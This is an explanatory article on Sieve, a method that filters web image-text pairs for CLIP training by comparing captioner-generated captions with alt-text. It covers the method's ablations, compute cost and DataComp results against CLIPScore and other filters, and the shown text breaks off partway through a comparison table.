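# Sieve: filtering image-text training data with captioning models

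## Why web image-text data is filtered, and where CLIPScore goes wrong

Sieve is a method for choosing training data for vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. Developers usually collect this data from the web, where billions of images come with some text, but much of that text describes its image badly or not at all. Sieve scores each image-text pair so that developers can keep the best ones. A captioning model trained on cleaner data writes descriptions of the image, and a second model measures how similar those descriptions are to the web text.

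Anas Mahmoud of the University of Toronto led the work as an intern at Meta. Mahmoud, Elhoushi and colleagues released the preprint, *SIEVE* (2023), in October 2023 and published *Sieve* (2024) at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, in June 2024. Ari Morcos is the last of the seven authors, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher in machine learning. The preprint lists Morcos's affiliation as FAIR, Meta's AI research lab, while the published paper lists it as DatologyAI, a data-curation company.

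### How CLIP learns from alt-text

Sieve selects training data for CLIP models. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, networks that turn an input into a vector (a list of numbers). One encodes images and the other encodes text, and they are trained to give an image and its text similar vectors. The trained model can then classify images without labelled examples of the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. It encodes the name of each candidate class as text and picks the name whose vector is most similar to the image's.

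"Similar" here means a high cosine similarity, which for two vectors $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

It runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the vectors, not on their lengths.

Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the cosine for all $N\times N$ combinations of an image with a text. The step then adjusts the encoders to raise the cosine of the $N$ real pairs and lower it for the $N^2-N$ others. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so every step set about 33,000 real pairings against more than a billion false ones. *Filter Like You Test* (2025), a later paper on filtering, writes the loss out in full. The image half is

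$$\ell_{\text{image}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log\frac{e^{\tau\langle u_i,v_i\rangle}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\tau\langle u_i,v_j\rangle}},$$

where $u_i$ is the vector of image $i$, $v_i$ is the vector of its text, and $\tau$ is a scale factor that the model also learns. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right text, out of all the texts in the batch. The text half swaps $u$ and $v$, and training minimizes the average of the two halves.

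This loss doesn't depend on whether text $i$ describes image $i$. In web data the text is usually alt-text, the description that a web page's author can attach to an image, mainly for people who use screen readers. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the home pages of the million most popular websites, where 22.1% of images had no alt-text. Of the images with alt-text, 10.9% had a useless one, such as the word "blank". Some authors write alt-text for search engines, and that text isn't necessarily accurate. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) shows an image of a bicycle from a raw web sample with the text "IMG_2187.jpg".

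Training on the bicycle picture lowers the loss by moving the picture's vector towards the vector of the file name it is paired with, and away from the vectors of all other texts in the batch, including any that mention bicycles.

Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, analyzed how mismatched pairs affect a simplified CLIP with linear encoders. In their model, a fraction $\eta$ of the $n$ pairs match, and in the rest the text is unrelated to the image. The error in what the encoders learn scales as $1/(\eta\sqrt{n})$. If only a quarter of the pairs match, the error is four times what $n$ clean pairs would give, and making up for it without filtering takes sixteen times as much data. A perfect filter would leave $\eta n$ clean pairs, so the error would scale as $1/\sqrt{\eta n}$. In the same example, that is twice the error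 from $n$ clean pairs, so discarding the mismatched three quarters of the data halves the error.

Real filters make mistakes, but Pareek and colleagues prove the same rate for an imperfect filter when $\eta$ is large. When $\eta$ is small, their bound doesn't depend on it. Their filter scores the pairs with a model trained on the same noisy data. The proof assumes that the mismatches are random, which is a strong assumption because bad alt-text on the web is often related to the page it appears on, and so to the image.

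### CLIPScore as a filter

In papers on filtering, "alignment" means how well a text describes its image, not how well an AI system follows human values. Nobody can check billions of pairs by hand, and a trained CLIP model is an obvious substitute. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes filtering as the reverse of training. Both make paired vectors more similar, but training changes the model while the data stays fixed, and filtering changes the data while the model stays fixed.

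The CLIPScore of an image $I$ and a text $T$ is the cosine similarity of their vectors under an existing CLIP model with encoders $E_{\text{image}}$ and $E_{\text{text}}$:

$$f_{\text{CLIP}}(I,T)=\cos\big(E_{\text{image}}(I),\,E_{\text{text}}(T)\big).$$

The name comes from *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the score to grade machine-written captions without human reference captions. Its formula multiplies the cosine by 2.5 and sets negative values to zero, because the observed cosines ranged only from about 0 to 0.4. Neither step changes the order of pairs with positive scores, so a filter can skip both.

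CLIPScore worked well for its original purpose, judging image captions. When Hessel and colleagues tested it on pairs of human-written captions, one right and one wrong, it scored the right one higher 99.3% of the time. It still did so 87.2% of the time when the wrong caption differed by a single noun phrase, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". They found it weaker on captions for news photographs, which need knowledge from outside the picture. This was an early sign of the trouble with web data, where a lot of text is about an image's context.

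A score-based filter scores every pair in the pool and keeps the highest-scoring fraction $k$. Mahmoud and colleagues write this as $\text{prune}_f(\mathcal{D},k)$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the pool and $f$ is any scoring function. Sieve uses the same rule with a different $f$.

Some teams set a fixed cut-off instead. LAION-2B, a public set of two billion pairs, includes only English pairs with a CLIPScore above 0.28. For a given pool and model, the two approaches are equivalent. But a raw score means little without knowing which CLIP model produced it. In the web data of Gadre and colleagues, the top 30% begins at 0.281 with OpenAI's smaller ViT-B/32 model and at 0.243 with its larger ViT-L/14.

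### How DataComp compares filters

If two teams filter data differently and also train differently, it is hard to tell how much the filters affected their results. Gadre and colleagues built the DataComp benchmark to remove this problem. Its largest pool has 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed unsafe content and near-copies of the test images, and blurred faces. The smaller pools are random subsets of this one, and Mahmoud and colleagues tested Sieve on three of them, mainly the medium and large ones.

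| Scale | Pairs in the pool | Training samples seen | Image encoder | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12.8 million | 12.8 million | ViT-B/32 | 4,096 |
| Medium | 128 million | 128 million | ViT-B/32 | 4,096 |
| Large | 1.28 billion | 1.28 billion | ViT-B/16 | 8,192 |

In the filtering track, participants choose a subset of the pool, and the benchmark fixes everything else, including the learning rate. The benchmark trains a CLIP model from scratch on the subset, then evaluates it on 38 tests without further training.

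Of these tests, 35 are classification tasks, and they range from pets and traffic signs to satellite images. The other three count as retrieval. Flickr30k and MSCOCO ask the model to find the text for an image and the image for a text, and WinoGAViL asks it to match images with words by association. Results tables usually give separate figures for

- ImageNet, a test with 1,000 kinds of object;
- six harder or altered relatives of ImageNet, such as one made of sketches;
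- VTAB, a varied collection of 13 visual tasks;
- retrieval;
- the average over all 38 tasks.

Every model that Gadre and colleagues evaluated scored close to random guessing on five of the 38 tasks: two with artificial scenes, one on judging distances from a car, and two on spotting cancer in tissue (Camelyon17 and PatchCamelyon). They kept these tasks in the average because leaving them out made no substantial difference to their conclusions, but a filter could easily gain or lose a few points on one of them by luck.

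The benchmark also fixes the number of training samples seen, whatever the size of the subset. At medium scale, this number is 128 million. Without filtering, the model sees each pair once. The usual CLIPScore subset, the top 30%, has 38 million pairs, so the model sees each a little more than three times. Sieve's subset has 24 million pairs, so the model sees each about five times. A strict filter therefore uses the same amount of training compute, but spends it on repeats of fewer, hopefully better pairs.

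Filtering leaves less data to train on, and when Gadre and colleagues picked subsets at random, smaller ones always did worse. With CLIPScore, however, the best results came from keeping about 30% of the pool. At medium scale, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 27.3%, which makes CLIPScore a strong baseline for any new filter.

### The pairs that CLIPScore misjudges

Mahmoud and colleagues call CLIPScore one of the most effective filtering methods, but argue that it makes two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a poorly aligned pair that gets a high score and ends up in the training data. A false negative is a well-aligned pair that gets a low score, so the filter discards it. They illustrate these mistakes with four pictures.

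One of CLIPScore's false positives pairs an image of a living room with a large window and a couch with the alt-text "The Best Places to Stay in Kaikoura, New Zealand", and scores 0.30. Another pairs an image of a construction site with a news text about an evacuation and a road closure in Pennsylvania, and scores 0.31. In the false negatives, the text clearly matches the image. One pairs a picture of the Sphinx with "The Great Sphinx of Giza". Another pairs a picture of an indoor swimming pool with "A view of the interior pool", and scores 0.23.

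Under DataComp's cut-offs, the filter would keep the living room and drop the swimming pool with either ViT-L/14 or ViT-B/32. With ViT-L/14, the living room's score of 0.30 is in the top tenth of the data, while the swimming pool's 0.23 just misses the top 30%. With ViT-B/32, the living room is at about the top fifth and the swimming pool is in the lower half.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute these errors to CLIP's training data, since OpenAI also trained it on noisy web pairs. That data presumably included many pleasant rooms under travel headlines, so CLIP learned to associate the two, producing false positives. For the false negatives, they suggest that pairs like these may have been rare in the training data, or that similar images may have appeared there with other, noisy labels. The preprint also listed a third fault, a bias towards samples that resemble CLIP's training data. The published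 abstract no longer lists it, and attributes both false positives and false negatives to the noisy labels.

The explanation is plausible, but Sieve doesn't test it directly, and doing so would require CLIP's training set, which OpenAI never released. Noise alone can't be the whole explanation. In the theory of Pareek and colleagues, a model trained on noisy pairs is still a useful filter, because random mismatches don't teach it anything consistent. Mismatches that follow a pattern, such as photos of hotel rooms paired with travel headlines, would mislead CLIP.

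The verdict on the living room is also debatable. The picture may well show a place to stay in Kaikoura, though the text doesn't describe what is visible. Whether that makes it a bad training pair depends on what the model is for, and one of DataComp's 38 tasks, Country211, involves identifying the country where a photograph was taken. Hong and colleagues complain more generally that this literature has no good definition of "alignment", and the living room seems to me a fair example of why that matters.

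Four chosen pictures can't show how common such mistakes are. The closest thing to a count of false positives is in *T-MARS*, for which Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) examined 500 pairs from LAION data by hand. CLIPScore had already filtered this data, so any mismatches they found had passed the filter. In 3.7% of the pairs, the image and text had no connection. In another 20.7%, the only connection was writing inside the image, as on a book cover, and such pairs teach a model to read more than to recognize objects. Outright mismatches therefore seem fairly rare after filtering, though it isn't clear whether Maini and colleagues would have counted the living room as one.

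False negatives are harder to count because someone would have to search the discarded data for good pairs. When Hong and colleagues ran the top-30% filter on DataComp's small pool, 48% of the pairs with English text passed. English made up about 36% of their sample, so roughly 20% of the other pairs passed. These aren't error rates, because some of the discarded texts were surely bad. But OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, so its text encoder handles other languages poorly and can give an accurate description in one of them a low score. This is consistent with the bias that the preprint named and the published abstract left out.

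A more basic problem is that a low score doesn't distinguish a wrong pair from a correct one that is hard for the model. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* still calls this distinction "notoriously challenging" to make from a single model's loss alone. Sieve also uses other models, trained on different data, to check the pairs.

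## Scoring a dataset with Sieve, step by step

Sieve generates several captions for each image and scores the pair using the caption closest to the alt-text. Mahmoud and colleagues give the example of a picture of a rabbit with the alt-text "An image of a rabbit eating a slice of apple". One generated caption is only "An image of a rabbit", but another is "White and brown rabbit eating an apple", which is close to the alt-text.

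Sieve rests on two hypotheses. The first is that a captioner is more likely to produce something similar to the alt-text when the alt-text fits the image. The second is that this holds even for "hard" alt-text, which fits the image but which the captioner would be unlikely to write itself. Hard alt-text is a good reason not to score a pair by the probability that the captioner gives to the alt-text, since it would get a low score despite being accurate.

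Mahmoud and colleagues test these hypotheses by changing one setting at a time, filtering DataComp's medium pool, training a CLIP model on the result and comparing averages over the 38 tasks. They don't check the hypotheses against hand-labelled pairs. Each figure is the mean of three runs, but the tables don't give the spread between runs, so a difference of a few tenths of a point may be noise. Filtering with CLIPScore gives an average of 32.63, and Sieve with its final settings gives 34.03.

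### Captioning the image

The captioner is BLIP, a model with an image encoder and a decoder that generates text. Sieve uses a version trained on 14 million image-text pairs from three curated web collections (Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M and SBU Captions) and two smaller human-annotated datasets (COCO and Visual Genome). That is about a thirtieth of the data used to train OpenAI's CLIP, so Sieve relies on the captioner's training data being clean rather than plentiful.

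Another version of BLIP adds 115 million noisy web pairs from LAION to the training data. BLIP's developers reported that this version produces better captions, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that it makes a worse filter, with an average of 33.05. It also does worse when the filter keeps only the top 10% or 15% of the pool, with a wider gap on ImageNet of 1.75 to 3.5 points.

This is the paper's best evidence that noisy training data harms a filter, because the two versions differ only in their data. The LAION pairs had already passed a CLIPScore filter, so the remaining mismatches were ones CLIPScore had missed. A captioner that learns from these mismatched pairs may well pick up the same false associations.

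Clean data isn't enough, however. Mahmoud and colleagues also tried GIT, a captioner with a simpler design and 10 million training pairs:

| Filter | ImageNet | VTAB | Retrieval | Average of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 27.13 | 33.90 | 24.17 | 32.63 |
| Sieve with GIT | 27.47 | 33.20 | 27.27 | 32.40 |
| Sieve with BLIP, 129 million pairs | 27.85 | 33.45 | 26.35 | 33.05 |
| Sieve with BLIP, 14 million pairs | 29.60 | 35.07 | 28.57 | 34.03 |

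With GIT as the captioner, Sieve alone scores slightly below CLIPScore on average. Mahmoud and colleagues present the GIT runs as a check that Sieve generalizes to other captioners, but on the overall average, only the fused score (described below) supports that. The retrieval gain is more robust, at about 3 points even with GIT.

Some of BLIP's retrieval gain may come from COCO, which is part of BLIP's training data and also one of the three retrieval tests. If a captioner writes in COCO's style, Sieve will give higher scores to alt-text in that style, and a CLIP model trained on such text has an advantage on the COCO test.

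### Sampling eight captions

A picture has many correct descriptions, and a single caption may miss the one in the alt-text. Sieve therefore generates eight captions per image, using nucleus sampling to make them differ.

A captioner writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and draws the next token from that set in proportion to their probabilities. The random draw allows different captions for the same image, whereas always taking the most probable token would give the same caption every time. Excluding the least probable tokens makes the captioner less likely to pick an absurd one.

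Sieve uses $p=0.9$. Suppose that after "a rabbit eating an", the model gives "apple" a probability of 0.60, "orange" 0.25, "egg" 0.10, and all other tokens a combined 0.05. The first two add up to only 0.85, so the model samples from the first three and excludes the rest. The chance of "apple" is then 0.60/0.95, or 63%. Sieve limits captions to 5 to 20 tokens.

*Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022), an earlier study of captions as training data, used BLIP with the same $p$ and shows how much the captions vary. For one photograph, BLIP wrote "The men are walking on a dirt ground with equipment in the background." Another caption for the same photograph describes officials and soldiers in a desert looking at a vehicle with missiles. Alt-text about a missile launcher would match the second caption far better than the first.

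| Captions per image | ImageNet | Average of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.60 | 32.50 |
| 2 | 29.00 | 33.40 |
| 4 | 29.53 | 33.70 |
| 8 | 29.60 | 34.03 |

With one caption, Sieve is no better than CLIPScore on average, so its whole advantage in these runs depends on sampling more than one. The average was still rising at eight captions, the most Mahmoud and colleagues tried. Extra captions also make a mismatched alt-text more likely to resemble one by accident, but the results suggest that well-matched texts benefit more.

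### Removing phrases about the medium

Captions and alt-text often contain phrases such as "picture of" or "photo of", which describe the medium and not the content. The model that compares the texts learned from general writing, so it treats two sentences that both mention a picture as related. Sieve deletes these phrases using a fixed list. Mahmoud and colleagues show the effect on the similarity between "A picture of a cat" and three other texts:

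| Other text | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| A picture of a happy dog | 0.520 | 0.389 |
| An animal | 0.469 | 0.569 |
| A mammal | 0.399 | 0.502 |

Before the deletion, the text about a dog is the closest to the text about the cat. Afterwards it is the furthest away, and the two texts that are true of a cat rank higher. These are only examples, and Mahmoud and colleagues report no training run without this step, so its effect on the final CLIP model is unknown.

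It's also unclear which texts they cleaned. The paper's equation and main text remove the phrases from both the captions and the alt-text, but the pseudocode in the appendix removes them only from the captions. If the alt-text is "A picture of a cat" and a cleaned caption is "an animal", the pair scores 0.469 with the pseudocode and 0.569 with the equation. Following the pseudocode would therefore penalize some accurate alt-text for its wording. The pseudocode also calls $k$ the fraction "to prune", although it keeps the top $k$ percent. The authors probably intended the equation, but anyone reproducing Sieve should check the public code.

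### Comparing the texts

Each text now goes through a sentence encoder, a language model trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. Sieve uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small encoder trained on a very large number of text pairs. Write $S$ for the encoder, $M$ for the deletion of medium phrases, and $T^G_1,\dots,T^G_r$ for the $r$ generated captions. The Sieve score of an image $I$ with alt-text $T$ is

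$$f_{\text{Sieve}}(I,T)=\max_{1\le j\le r}\cos\big(S(M(T^G_j)),\,S(M(T))\big).$$

Sieve takes the maximum, so one good match is enough. An average would lower the rabbit's score for every caption that left out the apple.

Captioners use a much narrower vocabulary than the web does, so the encoder has to match differently worded descriptions of the same scene, such as "a large indoor swimming pool with a skylight" and "A view of the interior pool". Mahmoud and colleagues argue that a good encoder makes up for the limited range of the captions, so the captioner can learn from a small dataset. The encoder also has to be fast, and this one belongs to a class of models with tens of millions of parameters, compared with billions for large language models.

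The choice of text encoder matters more than any other in the ablations. Replacing the sentence encoder with BLIP's own text encoder lowers the average from 34.03 to 31.85, which is below CLIPScore's. Using CLIP's text encoder lowers it to 25.90, about the same as the 25.8 that DataComp reports for no filtering. The scores from CLIP's text encoder are therefore useless for filtering, though they probably aren't random, since a random fifth of the pool should do worse than the whole pool.

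This is probably because CLIP's loss compares texts only with images, so training doesn't directly require two paraphrases to be closer to each other than to an unrelated sentence. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the three encoders on nine sentences in three groups of similar meaning, and the sentence encoder separated the groups best. *SynC* (2025), which cleans up datasets of machine-generated images, also uses the highest similarity between a text and several captions in its score. It too worked better with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 than with the text encoder of SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP.

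### Fusing with CLIPScore

The Sieve score can stand alone, but the paper's best overall averages come from combining it with CLIPScore. The two scores have different ranges, so Mahmoud and colleagues first rescale each one to run from 0 to 1 over the pool $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\bar f(I,T)=\frac{f(I,T)-\min_{\mathcal{D}}f}{\max_{\mathcal{D}}f-\min_{\mathcal{D}}f}.$$

The fused score is then a weighted average:

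$$f_{\text{Sieve+CLIP}}(I,T)=(1-\alpha)\,\bar f_{\text{Sieve}}(I,T)+\alpha\,\bar f_{\text{CLIP}}(I,T).$$

The average over the 38 tasks is 34.03 without CLIPScore ($\alpha=0$), 34.40 at $\alpha=0.3$, 35.15 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 34.35 at $\alpha=0.7$, so Mahmoud and colleagues use 0.5. They chose this value by its results on the same 38 tasks as in their main comparison, which probably inflates the medium-scale result a little. The large pool is a cleaner test because they tuned nothing on it.

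Fusion can help because filtering by each score keeps rather different data. On the medium pool, 30% of the pairs in either score's top fifth are in both. Each top fifth therefore shares about 46% of its pairs with the other, compared with 20% for two unrelated scores. Fusion also helps with the weaker captioner, GIT, where the fused score averages 33.70, about a point above CLIPScore.

The living room in Kaikoura and the indoor swimming pool, two of the pairs that CLIPScore misjudges, show how the fused score works. Mahmoud and colleagues give the Sieve score and CLIPScore for each pair, but not the lowest and highest scores in the data, so the calculation below assumes that Sieve scores run from −0.2 to 1.0 and CLIPScores from −0.1 to 0.5.

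| | Living room, Kaikoura | Indoor swimming pool |
|---|---|---|
| Sieve score | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Rescaled (assumed range) | (0.12 + 0.2)/1.2 = 0.27 | (0.65 + 0.2)/1.2 = 0.71 |
| CLIPScore | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Rescaled (assumed range) | (0.30 + 0.1)/0.6 = 0.67 | (0.23 + 0.1)/0.6 = 0.55 |
| Fused score, $\alpha=0.5$ | 0.47 | 0.63 |

CLIPScore alone ranks the living room pair above the swimming pool pair, but the fused score reverses the order. Whether a score of 0.63 is high enough to keep the swimming pool pair depends on how the other pairs in the dataset score.

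The reversal doesn't depend much on the assumed values. Comparing two pairs cancels out the minimums, so only the widths of the ranges matter. If Sieve scores span 1.2, the living room would stay ahead only if all CLIPScores in the data spanned no more than about 0.16. With the ViT-L/14 model, the middle 80% of DataComp's pairs already span 0.17.

The width of each score's range generally affects the weighting, and a few extreme pairs determine that width. A single pair with an unusually high CLIPScore would squeeze all the other rescaled CLIPScores together and reduce their influence on the ranking. The two scores therefore may not count equally at a weight of 0.5, and the best weight could differ in another pool.

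### Keeping the top fifth

The last step is to choose how much of the ranked pool to keep. Mahmoud and colleagues tried keeping 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of the medium pool. Sieve's average score rose from 30.90 at 10% to 32.70 at 15% and peaked at 34.03 at 20%. In Gadre and colleagues' runs, CLIPScore averaged 32.8 at its best fraction, 30%, and 32.2 at 20%, so Sieve at 20% scored higher than CLIPScore at either fraction.

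Mahmoud and colleagues consider it an advantage that Sieve does better with less data. Sieve's top fifth may have fewer bad pairs, so the model gains more from seeing the pairs in it repeatedly. But Sieve may also run out of good pairs sooner, because it gives low scores to accurate alt-text about things a captioner wouldn't mention, such as names and places. The averages are consistent with both explanations.

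A fifth of 128 million is 25.6 million, but the paper reports 24 million pairs for Sieve, probably because some images had disappeared from the web. DataComp distributes links to images, not the images themselves. *Filter Like You Test* reports that only 119 million of the 128 million images could be downloaded, a fifth of which is 23.8 million, and estimates that the missing images lowered accuracy by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. If Mahmoud and colleagues had the same problem, Sieve would have been at a slight disadvantage against DataComp's published results.

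### The cost of captioning

Sieve's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Eight captions for each of the 1.28 billion images in the large pool come to about 10 billion, and the captioner generates each one token by token. CLIPScore needs only one pass through an encoder for each image and one for each text. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report how much computing time the captions took.

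*SynC*, a separate paper, reports that Sieve took 36.7 hours to process 542,401 pairs on an RTX A6000 GPU, including 36 hours to prepare the captions. CLIPScore took 0.9 hours, about one-fortieth of the time. Sieve's caption preparation ran at only about four images a second, and *SynC* lists the same 36 hours for a method that rewrites captions, so the figure may reflect a heavier captioner than the one Mahmoud and colleagues used.

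Faster hardware and software reduce the GPU time needed for captioning, but it remains large compared with training. BLIP2, a bigger successor to BLIP, can caption about 75 images a second on one A100 GPU. At that speed, captioning every image in the large pool once takes about 4,700 GPU-hours, while training DataComp's large CLIP model takes about 960. The original BLIP is smaller and can encode each image once for all eight captions, so Sieve should need much less than eight times 4,700 hours, but it could still easily need more GPU time than the training run. DataComp's fixed compute budget covers only training, so the benchmark results don't account for the GPU time spent on captioning.

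Captioning on this scale was already possible when Sieve appeared. Schuhmann, Köpf and colleagues (2022) used a larger version of BLIP to generate 40 captions for each of the 600 million images in *LAION COCO*, a dataset released in September 2022. They made these 24 billion captions, more than twice the number Sieve needs for the large pool, partly with idle computing capacity.

Replacing BLIP with a current captioner would take much more compute. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports about 12,700 hours on H200 GPUs for 514.6 million captions from a Qwen3.5 model. At the same rate, 10 billion captions would take about 250,000 hours. It is doubtful that better captions would improve the filter enough to justify this, since the BLIP version with the better captions made the worse filter.

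Developers need to generate the captions only once per pool. With the captions saved, they can change the sentence encoder, the list of phrases or the fusion weight with little extra computation, and they can train any number of models on the filtered data. *SynC* doesn't generate captions. For each image, it looks up the two closest texts in an existing collection of captions and compares the image's own text with those. The whole procedure took 2.3 hours on the same 542,401 pairs. However, it used a collection of clean captions that suited its images, and many web images may have no close match in such a collection.

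Saved captions don't help when data arrives as a continuous stream. In *ReSpec*, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2025) filter video-text data as it arrives and must accept or discard each item immediately. They call Sieve impractical for this because it needs a captioner, though they didn't time it. Sieve's ranking is also an obstacle, because the top fifth can't be identified until every item has been scored. A fixed cut-off from an earlier sample could replace the ranking, but the captioner would still have to process each item before the system could decide.

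## What Sieve gains over CLIPScore and how it compares with later filters

Mahmoud and colleagues tested Sieve on three DataComp pools. The fused score, Sieve+CLIPScore, has a higher average than CLIPScore on all three. Sieve alone clearly beats CLIPScore on the medium pool but has a lower average on the large one.

| Pool | Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | VTAB | Retrieval | Average of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
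| Small | CLIPScore | 3.8M | 5.1 | 19.0 | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| Small | Sieve | 3.0M | 6.0 | 18.2 | 13.6 | 17.4 |
| Small | Sieve+CLIPScore | 2.4M | 6.0 | 19.8 | 13.3 | 18.0 |
| Medium | CLIPScore | 38M | 27.3 | 33.8 | 25.1 | 32.8 |
| Medium | Sieve | 24M | 29.4 | 35.2 | 28.9 | 34.6 |
| Medium | Sieve+CLIPScore | 24M | 30.3 | 36.2 | 27.8 | 35.4 |
| Large | CLIPScore | 384M | 57.8 | 53.8 | 46.6 | 52.9 |
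| Large | Sieve | 235M | 57.3 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.3 |
| Large | Sieve+CLIPScore | 235M | 59.7 | 54.8 | 51.1 | 54.6 |

The abstract of the published paper reports gains over CLIPScore of 2.6 points on the medium pool and 1.7 on the large one, and retrieval gains of 2.7 and 4.5 points. All four figures are for the fused score, though the abstract doesn't mention fusion. Sieve alone gains more on retrieval (3.8 and 5.4 points).

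Sieve's lead of 0.1 points on the small pool is well within the noise. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points across repeated runs at this scale. On the medium pool, using the three-run means from the ablations reduces Sieve's gain from 1.8 points to 1.4 but hardly changes the fused score's gain. Mahmoud and colleagues report no repeated runs for the large pool.

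On the large pool, Sieve trails by 1.8 points on VTAB. Its big lead in retrieval can't make up for its losses in classification, because only three of the 38 tasks test retrieval. In the preprint, Mahmoud and colleagues concluded that a method that works on a smaller pool can do less well on a larger one, and that CLIPScore is a useful addition, especially at larger scales. The published version omits this passage.

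### Stronger baselines than CLIPScore

CLIPScore is a weak baseline for retrieval. On the large pool, it reaches 46.6 in retrieval, while basic filtering, which only removes non-English text, very short text and badly sized images, reaches 48.0. LAION filtering, which keeps English pairs above a fixed CLIPScore, reaches 49.5. The fused score's retrieval gain is therefore 4.5 points over CLIPScore but 1.6 points over LAION filtering.

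Language may explain much of Sieve's retrieval gain over CLIPScore. The captions in Flickr30k and MSCOCO are in English, but figures from Hong and colleagues imply that about 40% of the pairs CLIPScore keeps from the small pool are not. BLIP writes English captions, so Sieve probably favours English alt-text. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report a run that would isolate the effect of language, such as one comparing Sieve with CLIPScore on English pairs only.

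The best baseline in DataComp combines CLIPScore with ImageNet-based selection. ImageNet-based selection sorts the pool's images into 100,000 clusters by their CLIP vectors and keeps the clusters closest to ImageNet's training images. On the large pool, the combination averages 53.7, only 0.9 points below the fused score. Adding the same selection to the fused score lowers its average to 53.6 but raises its ImageNet accuracy from 59.7 to 63.8.

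Mahmoud and colleagues argue that choosing data to resemble a test encourages overfitting to it, and the results support this. ImageNet and six related datasets make up seven of the 38 tasks but account for about 0.7 of the 0.8 points that ImageNet-based selection adds to CLIPScore's average. On the other 31 tasks, the fused score leads CLIPScore with ImageNet-based selection by about 1.5 points.

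A more awkward comparison for Sieve involves images that contain a lot of writing. Mahmoud and colleagues ran a text detector on the medium pool and dropped the fifth of the images with the largest area of text:

| Filter, medium pool | ImageNet | VTAB | Retrieval | Average of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 27.30 | 33.80 | 25.10 | 32.80 |
| CLIPScore without text-heavy images | 29.75 | 35.65 | 24.95 | 34.05 |
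| Sieve | 29.60 | 35.07 | 28.57 | 34.03 |
| Sieve without text-heavy images | 30.10 | 34.15 | 28.35 | 33.90 |

When text-heavy images are removed from the data, CLIPScore matches Sieve on average and is slightly ahead on ImageNet and VTAB. Removing them does not improve Sieve's average. This suggests that Sieve's advantage in classification on this pool comes largely from avoiding images that are mostly text, although equal scores can have different causes. The explanation is plausible because CLIP can recognize text in images, so it gives a book cover a high score when the alt-text repeats the title, whereas a captioner may only write that the picture shows a book.

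The pair counts also fit this explanation. The text detector removed 20% of the whole pool but about 37% of CLIPScore's selection, which fell from 38 million pairs to 24 million.

CLIPScore's retrieval result stays at about 25 when text-heavy images are removed, so avoiding text doesn't explain the retrieval gain. The fused score averages 35.15 over three runs, 1.1 points more than CLIPScore without text-heavy images, so avoiding text doesn't explain all of the benefit of fusion either. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't combine the fused score with the text detector, so it's unclear how much of its gain would remain if text-heavy images were also removed.

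Sieve is a good filter on its own on the medium pool, so the pairs it adds to CLIPScore's selection are probably useful. The small overlap between the two scores' top fifths doesn't by itself justify fusion, because two unrelated scores would overlap even less.

### Where Sieve helps and where it hurts

Mahmoud and colleagues plot the difference in performance between Sieve and CLIPScore on each of the 38 tasks. On the medium pool, Sieve's largest gain is on WinoGAViL, which tests matching images with words by association, and it also gains on Flickr30k and MSCOCO. They attribute these gains to Sieve's tendency to keep alt-text that correctly describes objects, their attributes and their relations. That fits the two caption tests well, but it is less obvious why it should help most with associations, which often go beyond what is visible.

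Sieve also does much better on the two cancer tests, Camelyon17 and PatchCamelyon, but this is weak evidence of a real improvement because models tend to score close to random guessing on both. The gain is more interesting on Dollar Street, a test with pictures of household items from families with very different incomes and backgrounds. Sieve does much better than CLIPScore on it at large scale, with or without fusion. This makes sense because Sieve selects for plain descriptions of everyday objects.

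Sieve's main losses are on tasks that involve reading: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and Rendered SST-2 (sentences shown as images). If Sieve avoids pairs whose alt-text repeats the writing in the picture, a model trained on its selection has fewer chances to learn to read. *HYPE* (2024), a paper on a later filter, makes the same point about T-MARS, Maini and colleagues' method for filtering out such pairs, arguing that removing all of them would lower scores on these three tests.

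Sieve also does worse on Country211, a test of recognizing countries, probably because it discards pairs like the living room in Kaikoura. Sieve alone would therefore be a poor choice for a model that needs to read signs or recognize places. Adding CLIPScore improves results on the reading tasks and Country211 and keeps most of the retrieval gain.

### Later filters on the medium pool

In the preprint, Mahmoud and colleagues claimed the best result on DataComp's large pool. The published version drops this claim without giving a reason and keeps only a narrower one, in the appendix, about ImageNet and retrieval when ImageNet-based selection is added. It also discusses DFN (data filtering networks), a strong competitor that the preprint doesn't mention.

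*Filter Like You Test* compares DFN and other later filters on the medium pool. It has no row for Sieve, so the first two rows below come from Sieve's own paper.

| Filter | Uses private data | ImageNet | Retrieval | Average of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sieve | No | 29.4 | 28.9 | 34.6 |
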